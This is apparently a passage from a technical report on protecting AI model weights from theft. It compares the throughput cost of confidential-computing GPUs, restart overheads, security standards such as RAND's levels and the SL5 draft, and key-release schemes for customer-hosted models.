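Other tests found much larger losses. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured a 35% to 63% loss of throughput with a small Llama model, and the loss tended to shrink with larger batches of requests. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured a loss of about a fifth on a B300 with the serving software's default settings.

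| Test | GPU and model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, Llama 3.1 8B | Batches of 1 to 64 | 35–63% |
| Asad and Grunseid, unmodified software | B200, Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
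| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 simultaneous requests, long replies | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang, default settings | B300, Qwen3.6-27B | 128 simultaneous requests | 21.5% |
| NVIDIA, tuned software | B300, Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% |

### Why the measurements differ

Software tuning probably explains most of the range, since Asad and Grunseid got both high and low figures on B200 GPUs. Their biggest improvement came from changing how the serving program SGLang copies each new token back to the CPU. This and related changes cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without confidential mode. NVIDIA's test used similar changes, while Wang and colleagues report no such tuning.

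Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed. Most of the delay comes from the encrypted path between the CPU and the GPU.

Serving programs normally transfer data while the GPU computes. While the GPU works on one token, the CPU collects the previous token and prepares the next piece of work. In confidential mode, transfers within one GPU session run one at a time, and the program has to wait for each to finish, even if the transfer was meant to be asynchronous, so the GPU is often idle. In Asad and Grunseid's test of unmodified software, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57% at the highest load.

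Each transfer also has a fixed delay, which Yin and Wang put at roughly 330 microseconds, and data then moves at about 11 gigabytes per second. Sending one megabyte would take about 0.4 milliseconds in a single transfer, but 330 milliseconds, almost 800 times as long, in 1,000 one-kilobyte transfers. The delay depends on the software. Asad and Grunseid attribute only 3 to 6 microseconds per small transfer to setting up the encryption, so most of the 330 microseconds probably comes from other steps.

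Confidential mode also adds about 12 microseconds to the time it takes to start each operation on the GPU. A serving program can reduce this delay with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of operations that the processor starts with one instruction. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, which ran about 181 operations per token, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when the processor started the operations separately, but only 4% longer when it used a graph. Real serving programs usually can't record the whole sequence in one graph.

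#### How much speed operators can recover

Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the throughput lost in confidential mode by changing one setting in the serving program vLLM. The change turned off the attempt to overlap transfers with computation, which confidential mode had made counterproductive. Throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without confidential mode.

They also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves the waiting to a separate thread. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with a normal 6,020. This closed about half of the gap. The paper says the patch recovers "up to 92%" of the gap, but 92% is the patched server's throughput as a share of normal throughput. The researchers lost access to the B300 before they could repeat this test. On an H200, the same idea improved throughput by 6–7%.

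Faster GPUs can lose a larger share of their performance, because they finish the computation sooner while the transfers take just as long. In Yin and Wang's tests, the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on a B300, although the B300 needed a newer version of the software.

The slowdown also depends on the workload. A lightly loaded server lost only 1.1% of its throughput in Yin and Wang's tests because the encrypted path was idle most of the time. When a server had to reload saved conversation data from main memory, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

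When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows it further. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s. They lost about 14% of throughput with 256-token replies but only about 3% with 2,048-token replies. Most of the encrypted traffic that slows the model occurs while it reads the prompt, so a longer reply spreads the delay over more tokens. With four GPUs, the loss on long replies fell to 1.5%, and throughput was still 94% of what eight GPUs achieved. The trillion-parameter model in the running example can't run on four B200s because together they have only about 732 GB of usable memory.

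Most of these researchers have a commercial interest in the results. NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Phala, where Yin and Wang work, sells confidential computing services, as does Asad and Grunseid's employer. All three companies benefit if customers believe the slowdown is small or easy to fix. But both pairs of researchers published their poor results alongside the good ones.

In the running example, a 3% loss would mean using 104 servers instead of 100. A loss of 3% is a reasonable target for tuned software and long replies, but an operator has to test its own workload. Power shouldn't add to the cost, since Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode didn't increase power use.

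### What frequent restarts cost

Loading the weights takes 80 seconds in the running example, which is 2.2% of a server's time if it restarts every hour and 13.3% if it restarts every ten minutes. The table compares this with an assumed five minutes for a complete start-up and gives the number of servers needed to do the work of 100.

| Time lost per restart | Daily restarts | Hourly restarts | Restarts every ten minutes |
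|---|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds, loading only | 0.09%, 101 servers | 2.2%, 103 servers | 13.3%, 116 servers |
| 5 minutes, assumed full start-up | 0.35%, 101 servers | 8.3%, 110 servers | 50%, 200 servers |

The 80 seconds exclude the time needed to start the operating system and the GPU driver, launch the serving program and record its CUDA graphs. They also exclude the time the old server spends finishing its last replies while it accepts no new requests. Starting a replacement early avoids an interruption for users but requires spare hardware while both servers run.

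Confidential computing adds to start-up time. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang needed 10 to 20 seconds to assign a group of connected GPUs to a confidential virtual machine. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* says that its confidential virtual machines take longer to boot when they have more memory, and that machines using Intel TDX also take longer to shut down.

Attestation is quick. Schambach and colleagues attested a processor and an H200 together in an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 attempts. The conditions were favorable because the verifier ran on the same machine and skipped one signature check that didn't work with their pre-production processor. Adding 1.16 seconds to the hourly 80-second load raises the share of time lost from 2.22% to 2.25%.

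Loading the weights has a much larger effect. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, a model of about 63 GB, onto one B300 in confidential mode. This took 287 seconds with vLLM's default loader and 8.4 seconds with their best one, which opened several GPU sessions in advance and sent data through them in parallel. Adding the attestation time from the other study would give about 288 and 9.5 seconds. Both loading times are for confidential mode, so they don't show how much that mode slowed the default loader. The 8.4 seconds also exclude opening the sessions, which a newly started server would have to do first.

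At the default loader's speed, loading a terabyte would take about 76 minutes, so a server that restarted every hour would never finish. At the faster speed, it would take a little over two minutes. Loading onto eight GPUs in parallel could shorten both times.

Asad and Grunseid measured copying from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode and 51.6 GB per second normally. If each of eight GPUs receives 125 GB at the same time, the copying takes 36 seconds instead of 2.4. An operator can avoid much of this wait by copying the first weights to the GPUs while the rest are still arriving over the network.

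Every restart also erases the KV cache and any processed prompts kept for reuse. When a user returns to a long conversation, the new server has to process the earlier text again. The operator could save this data elsewhere and reload it, but the data would then outlive the server, which weakens the privacy benefit of restarting. Reloading is also slow in confidential mode, as the 935-millisecond wait illustrates.

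### Which accelerators support confidential computing?

NVIDIA has the most established support for confidential computing. Its confidential mode is available on Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200, and on the Blackwell RTX PRO 6000, B200 and B300.

Cloud customers may have fewer choices than the hardware allows. Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with a single H100 or a single RTX PRO 6000, but doesn't let customers cluster them. Neither GPU has more than 96 GB of memory, so the running example's model wouldn't fit. According to Google Cloud's *release notes* (2026), the RTX PRO 6000 option became generally available on August 7 and uses AMD SEV, which lacks the protections against tampering that SEV-SNP added.

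Google's publications conflict on whether its confidential computing covers TPUs. In a July 2026 blog post, Messenger and Kularathna wrote that Confidential GKE Nodes, the confidential machines in Google's Kubernetes service, extend memory encryption and attestation to TPUs. But according to Google Cloud's *Encrypt workload data in-use with Confidential GKE Nodes*, these nodes run on Google's Confidential VMs and require a machine type that supports confidential computing. The list of supported types includes no TPU machines, and Google Cloud states that customers can't attach TPUs to Confidential VMs. The technical documentation is more specific than the blog post, so customers should assume that Confidential GKE Nodes don't protect TPU workloads.

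Google does protect TPUs in its own Private AI Compute service, where it controls both the hardware and the software. It extended its hardware security architecture to TPUs for that service, starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. The newer TPU 8tx isn't on the list of supported machine types either, despite its advertised hardware protection.

AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro System protect the host, but that protection doesn't automatically extend to an AMD GPU or to Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. A developer who wants confidential computing on either chip should ask the supplier whether the chip can sign its own attestation report and protect its connection to the host processor.

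Short lifetimes don't require any of these features, because the operator's scheduler can destroy and recreate a server regardless of which chip it contains. *TPU resources in Compute Engine* lists three TPU versions that customers can use through Google Cloud's ordinary virtual machine service. A developer with several kinds of accelerator can therefore apply one restart policy to all of them, as long as each chip clears its memory between jobs. This is a strong practical argument for short lifetimes, especially for a developer whose chips have no confidential mode.

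The two approaches can also conflict. Google Cloud doesn't support reservations for virtual machines that use TDX or SEV-SNP, so an operator that deletes one may have to wait for a replacement. Its confidential GPU machines can't move to another host while running, so host maintenance interrupts them. Google also charges extra for Confidential GKE Nodes.

### Debugging and monitoring

Confidential mode disables some of the tools that engineers use to find out why a model is slow. Asad and Grunseid explain that NVIDIA's profiler stops recording GPU activity because detailed traces could leak protected data. The GPU's event timers also become unreliable and can report negative durations. Some serving software uses these timers to choose the fastest version of an operation, so it may choose a slower one unless someone switches it to another clock. Engineers can still profile the CPU from inside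 the virtual machine and measure overall speed.

Crashes are harder to investigate too. Google Cloud's virtual machines with SEV-SNP or TDX don't support kdump, a Linux tool that saves the contents of memory after a system crash, so Google recommends reading console logs instead. Schambach and colleagues disabled memory dumps inside their confidential virtual machine because a Kubernetes administrator can run commands there and could use a dump to read the application's secrets.

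Engineers can use all their normal tools on a short-lived server while it is running, but evidence of a fault disappears when the scheduler destroys the server. A memory leak that takes 20 hours to cause a crash will never crash a server that runs for one hour. This benefits users, but engineers may not notice the bug. The operator can delay destroying a faulty server to examine it, but this also gives any intruder on the server more time.

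Under either approach, engineers can try to reproduce a fault on a separate test server with invented prompts and confidential mode switched off. This works poorly for faults that appear only with real traffic or only in confidential mode. Google can also collect anonymous statistics from the live Private AI Compute service by combining users' data inside protected environments before anyone at the company sees the results. Engineers can use these statistics to notice that errors are increasing, but not to find the prompt that caused a particular error.

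## What do security standards ask for, and what changes when the customer owns the machines?

Several published documents recommend how much protection a developer should give its model. They call for hardware protection against the strongest attackers, but give much less guidance on how long a server or credential should last.

### RAND's five levels

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Each level names the attackers a system should withstand and lists measures that would probably stop them. A developer must meet all the lower levels before claiming a higher one. The table also uses the maturity grades of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to show how zero-trust requirements rise.

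| Level | Attackers it should stop | Zero-trust grade | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None | Not listed |
| SL2 | More capable outsiders, short of organised crime | Initial | Not listed |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Advanced | Not listed |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Optimal | Required "when available" |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Optimal | Carried over from SL4 |

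RAND found overwhelming agreement among experts on only two subjects, one of which was confidential computing. The experts called it the strategic next step for protecting weights, although RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. Chip makers and cloud providers now sell it, so fewer developers can cite the words "when available" as a reason not to use it, at least for models that fit on the machines being sold.

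RAND introduces it at SL4 because attackers at that level may be able to use many unpublished software flaws. At the most critical points, RAND therefore no longer accepts assurances that depend on software or on general-purpose hardware. By that reasoning, a scheduler that destroys servers every day could be one of the four independent security layers that SL4 requires, but it couldn't replace the hardware layer.

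RAND's summaries of SL3 to SL5 don't mention scheduled rebuilding. The closest measure, at SL3, is to frequently compare each system with an approved configuration, or "gold image". This can reveal an intruder's changes, whereas a rebuild removes them even if no one has noticed them. The summaries do include short-lived permission indirectly, through zero trust, since one of NIST's zero-trust tenets is to grant access one session at a time.

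RAND also warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, an operator that keeps out unauthorized code very well may still lose its weights to someone who walks into the data center. This counts against simply replacing one approach with the other.

The upper levels are much less certain than they appear in the table. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which RAND wants hardware to enforce from SL4 upwards. Some considered these limits extremely useful and easy to live with, others useless and disruptive. Both groups could be right about different services, because a limit works well only where the legitimate output is small compared with the model.

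RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its earlier scale by proposing five similar levels for the know-how behind a model, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. Neither confidential servers nor short-lived ones offer much protection against that. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a practical guide, repeats a company's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. The attacks with memory interposers show that this is false for the server processors researchers have tested.

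### The SL5 Standard

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues provide a first draft of the requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026). They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

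The draft is mainly for a developer that uses its own models to automate AI research. The models run on a network with no outside connections, so a public chat service couldn't operate on it. The machines that hold the weights are in smaller isolated zones called Weight Enclaves.

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled on a figure, but if stealing the 1 TB model in the running example has to take at least a year, the limit is about 2.7 GB a day, or 250 kilobits per second. That is about 450 million words a day, which is probably plenty for a research group, especially if the developer removes the model's intermediate reasoning before sending results out. The public service in the running example sends 6 GB a day and would exceed the limit. The limit applies to the whole enclave, so it still works when the servers inside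 restart.

#### What the accelerators have to do

The most demanding technical requirements concern the accelerators:

- Each chip has its own identity and keys, which the manufacturer builds in and the host can't read.
- The chip decides which parts of its memory the host may access, and the host can't override the decision.
- Chips encrypt everything they send to each other.
- A chip runs only signed code, including the small programs that make up a model's calculations.
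- The chip resists physical tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data, and may erase the data when it detects an attempt.

Data arrives encrypted from its source, and the CPU never handles readable weights. The accelerator first shuts the host out of the relevant memory, then decrypts the data and does the computation. It encrypts the result before letting the host back in.

Commercial products don't meet these requirements yet. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment to isolate memory and verify code. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers exploited this dependence by combining forged CPU evidence with a genuine GPU report. A forged CPU report should be much less useful against an accelerator that receives the encrypted weights directly and controls access to them itself. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks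 from their guarantees, but SL5 systems have to withstand them.

Another gap is that individually harmless operations can be harmful in combination. Suppose one approved program copies a block of weights into a working area, and another sends the contents of that area to the host as a finished result. A hostile host could run the second straight after the first and receive the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and know of no commercial accelerator that prevents it. Gu and colleagues showed in tests that a hostile host can already reorder some calls to an H100.

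The draft suggests two remedies. One is the approach of Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order and the CPU is outside the trusted computing base. Alternatively, a developer could merge many operations into a few larger programs and verify that these leak nothing, even in combination. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but the developer's engineers would have more complicated software to maintain. Most of the other requirements must be designed into the chip before manufacture, so developers need to negotiate with suppliers years in advance.

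#### What the draft leaves out

The draft doesn't require operators to rebuild servers or shorten the life of credentials. It adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls but leaves out SI-14, the control on non-persistence. We can infer little from this omission about how its writers view short lifetimes, because the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, and an operator can shorten a credential's life in an afternoon. Later versions will add many ordinary controls from existing government standards.

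Two of its requirements do address weaknesses that short lifetimes are supposed to reduce. First, developers must verify attestation continuously and keep tamper-evident logs, whereas NVIDIA's usual procedure checks a server once, at startup. Second, sensitive operations on the weights or their keys require two authorized people, so an insider who wanted to add his own program to the key policy would have to persuade or deceive a colleague.

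### NIST's draft and the field-wide agenda

Most AI data centers aren't preparing for SL5. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published in July as Special Publication 800-239, covers a wider range of data centers. It analyzes threats and possible solutions as groundwork for later guidelines and has no graded levels.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend combining zero-trust access checks with confidential computing and a hardware root of trust, but they don't say how long servers or credentials should last. They also warn that a GPU may expose one customer's data to the next if nobody clears its memory, which is the kind of leak that LeftoverLocals demonstrated.

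The draft overstates the protection in places. Guo and Tomlinson write that zero trust prevents an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing the model. That is plausible if the component is a login server or a monitoring tool, but it isn't true of an inference server that has already decrypted the weights. They also describe confidential computing as protection against "hackers", but it doesn't stop an outsider who takes over the program inside the protected environment.

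The standards recommend recording queries together with responses to detect customers who are using a model's answers to train a copy. This conflicts with the idea of keeping no data. An operator could reduce the conflict by running the detection inside the protected environment and keeping only the alerts.

The draft is voluntary, and the comment period ended on September 25. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that the final version may be written into government procurement rules and private contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been. The firm also notes that the draft places more duties on data center operators than on model owners or users.

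Such a document would fill a gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models, and found that the standards don't even define model weights as a critical asset. Like Thiergart and colleagues, it recommends adapting NIST's catalogue instead of writing a new one.

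For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts where progress would help most. They interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society, then refined the results in a workshop. More than 20 people contributed, and participants scored possible priorities separately for importance and cost-effectiveness.

Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, behind a national deterrence strategy, better sharing of incident information, and rules for what AI agents may do. A tamper-resistant hardware module for storing and using weights ranked eighth. Neither is among the six areas that scored highest for cost-effectiveness, which are mostly guidance, planning and information sharing.

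Short lifetimes don't appear among the ten most important areas. Participants were choosing where new work was needed, and engineers already know how to issue a one-hour credential, so the omission isn't evidence against short lifetimes. The sample was small. Three of the authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing and helped design the study. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The disclosed conflicts mainly concern testing, audits and standards, but Irregular also has an interest in confidential computing through its work with Anthropic.

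None of these documents allows a developer to replace hardware protection with short server lifetimes. They also contain no arguments against short lifetimes, and a developer could follow all of them whether it rebuilds its servers once a year or once an hour.

### What developers disclose about their own weights

Outsiders can't tell which of RAND's levels most frontier developers have reached. Lisa Thiergart, lead author of the SL5 Standard, estimated in an undated FAR.AI talk that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She said that this was her personal estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. If she is right, most developers haven't reached the level at which RAND first asks for confidential computing.

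Anthropic has published more than most companies about how it protects its model weights, including its bandwidth limits and its prototypes of isolated environments. It also wrote a whitepaper on confidential inference with Irregular, but Irregular presents the paper as research on design principles and doesn't claim that Anthropic's live service follows them.

To judge a developer's protection, an outsider would want to know:

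- what share of its inference servers load the weights in confidential mode;
- who runs the service that releases the decryption key;
- how long a server runs before the operator rebuilds it;
- how much data can leave, and which systems are exempt from the limit.

Anthropic's reports don't answer the last question, and the much more detailed designs from Apple, Meta and Google concern their users' data. Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information from attackers. But withholding it would also hide whether a developer had planned a protection and never switched it on, so independent auditors are probably the best way to find out.

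### Weights on a customer's machines

Until now the developer, or a cloud provider it chose, has run the servers, but some customers want the model on machines they control. A bank may not want its data to leave its own network, and a government may insist on servers within its borders. NVIDIA adds that such customers could avoid paying for each use and predict their costs more easily.

When the customer owns the machines, the model owner loses control of every measure in the short-lived design. The customer runs the scheduler that destroys the servers, the broker that grants administrators access, and the network that limits outgoing data. A contract might require the customer to delete the model after 90 days, but the model owner would have only the customer's promise to do so. The customer could copy the weights on the first day, delete the original on the ninetieth, and truthfully report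 that the server is gone.

NVIDIA's reference architecture replaces part of that promise with confidential computing. The model owner encrypts the model before delivering it. The customer's Kubernetes system schedules the work as usual, but each group of containers runs inside a small confidential virtual machine, which receives the key to the weights only after attestation. The model owner doesn't see the customer's prompts or the answers.

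The companies don't have to show each other all their source code. They agree in advance on which software may run, which network connections it may use, what it may log and which evidence will unlock the model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party has to do and what it must not receive:

| Party | Trusted to | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Define the approved software and protect the model | The customer's stored data, platform logs or infrastructure |
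| Customer, as owner of the data | Decide what data may enter and what the service may log | Unencrypted weights or their keys |
| Platform operator | Keep the system available and run it as agreed | Unencrypted weights, their keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Make isolation, measurement and key release work correctly | Unencrypted weights or customer data, unless a contract allows it |
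| Application developer | Control users' access and follow the customer's rules on logging | Unencrypted weights or their keys |
| Key-release authority | Apply the key policy correctly and keep records | Administration of the cluster or its machines |
| End user | Supply permitted prompts and files | The model's internals or administrative control |

One company may fill several of these roles. A bank that runs the model in its own data center could be the data owner, platform operator, application developer and end user. The customer shouldn't also be the key-release authority, because it could then approve its own program for copying the weights. If the model owner takes the role, the customer can't start a new server when the owner's key service is unavailable. The table lists key release and running the machines as separate roles, but doesn't specify which company should release the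 keys.

The design protects the weights against administrators who try to read the server's memory, copy the stored model or attach debugging tools. NVIDIA says the remaining dangers include malicious software from the model provider, bugs in the inference program, applications that log prompts, a corrupt key administrator, side channels and physical attacks.

#### Why the customer is a difficult attacker

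These exceptions matter more when the suspected thief is the customer who owns the machines. In a public service, someone looking for a bug in the inference program has to send suspicious requests to the model owner, who may notice them. On its own machines, a customer can test malformed inputs for months and train an imitation of the model on as many answers as the hardware will produce, without the model owner seeing any of it.

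Physical attacks also become easier when the customer owns the machines, because the customer's own technicians can install a memory interposer without getting past guards. Lists of approved processors don't prevent this, since the attacker's processor is on the list.

The arrangement still has some value. Most customers aren't trying to steal the model, and a large company has a reputation and contracts to protect. With confidential computing, a dishonest employee needs special equipment or a software flaw to take the model, rather than just a copy command. A model owner that wants more assurance could require the customer to use a data center run by a third company. A theft would then succeed only if that company cooperated or failed to notice.

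#### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the terms on which a customer may use a model. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the standard lets the model's builder state the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights, and withdraw access if those conditions no longer hold.

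A key broker enforces the conditions using the same kind of attestation and key release as NVIDIA's design. The CPU must supply evidence, and the builder can also require evidence from the GPU. If anything fails to match, the broker does not release the key.

The release is a developer preview with a public suite of 91 tests, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests. Passing all 91 shows that the program applies the rules correctly to invented evidence. The tests use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Neither the tests nor the public demonstration uses real hardware protection. In the demonstration, the broker and the protected workload run in the same ordinary Python process and exchange a placeholder key.

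OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is stronger evidence that the standard can work, but it comes from the company that wrote the standard. A builder would still have to test the machine it plans to deploy a model on.

The broker also cannot detect that a signature was made with a stolen attestation key. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers to the published research on physical attacks.

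#### Permission that expires

Withdrawing access is a kind of ephemerality. It ends the customer's permission to decrypt the weights, although the customer may keep the encrypted file for years.

Refusing to release the key again doesn't stop a server that is already running, so the server's software has to stop without the customer's help. Suppose the approved program contacts the broker every hour and receives permission to run for another 24 hours. If the permission runs out, the program erases its keys and the weights. When the model's owner withdraws access, the model will then stop within a day, even if the customer disconnects the server from the network. If the broker fails, there are at least 23 hours to repair it before the customer's service stops. A shorter permission would end access sooner but make the service more vulnerable to broker failures.

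Each step in this example depends on confidential computing. The customer can't remove the time limit, because the altered program would have a different measurement and the broker would refuse to give it the key. The program also needs a clock that the customer can't turn back, like the one in Meta's Private Processing. Saving the server's memory before the permission ends wouldn't help the customer, because the copy would be encrypted. On an ordinary server, the customer could defeat the scheme by copying the decrypted weights during the first hour.

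A single successful attack on the hardware has the same result. A customer who extracted an attestation key while the permission was valid could obtain the key to the weights and keep the model permanently, however short the permission was.

Model owners therefore need hardware that can resist tampering by the customer who owns it. For SL5, RAND recommended developing a sealed device, adapted to machine learning, that stores keys and performs only a few permitted operations. The tamper-resistant module on Gekker and colleagues' list and the self-erasing accelerators in the SL5 draft have the same purpose. Until such products exist, model owners should assume that a determined customer with physical access can eventually get the weights, and should choose which models to send out on that basis.
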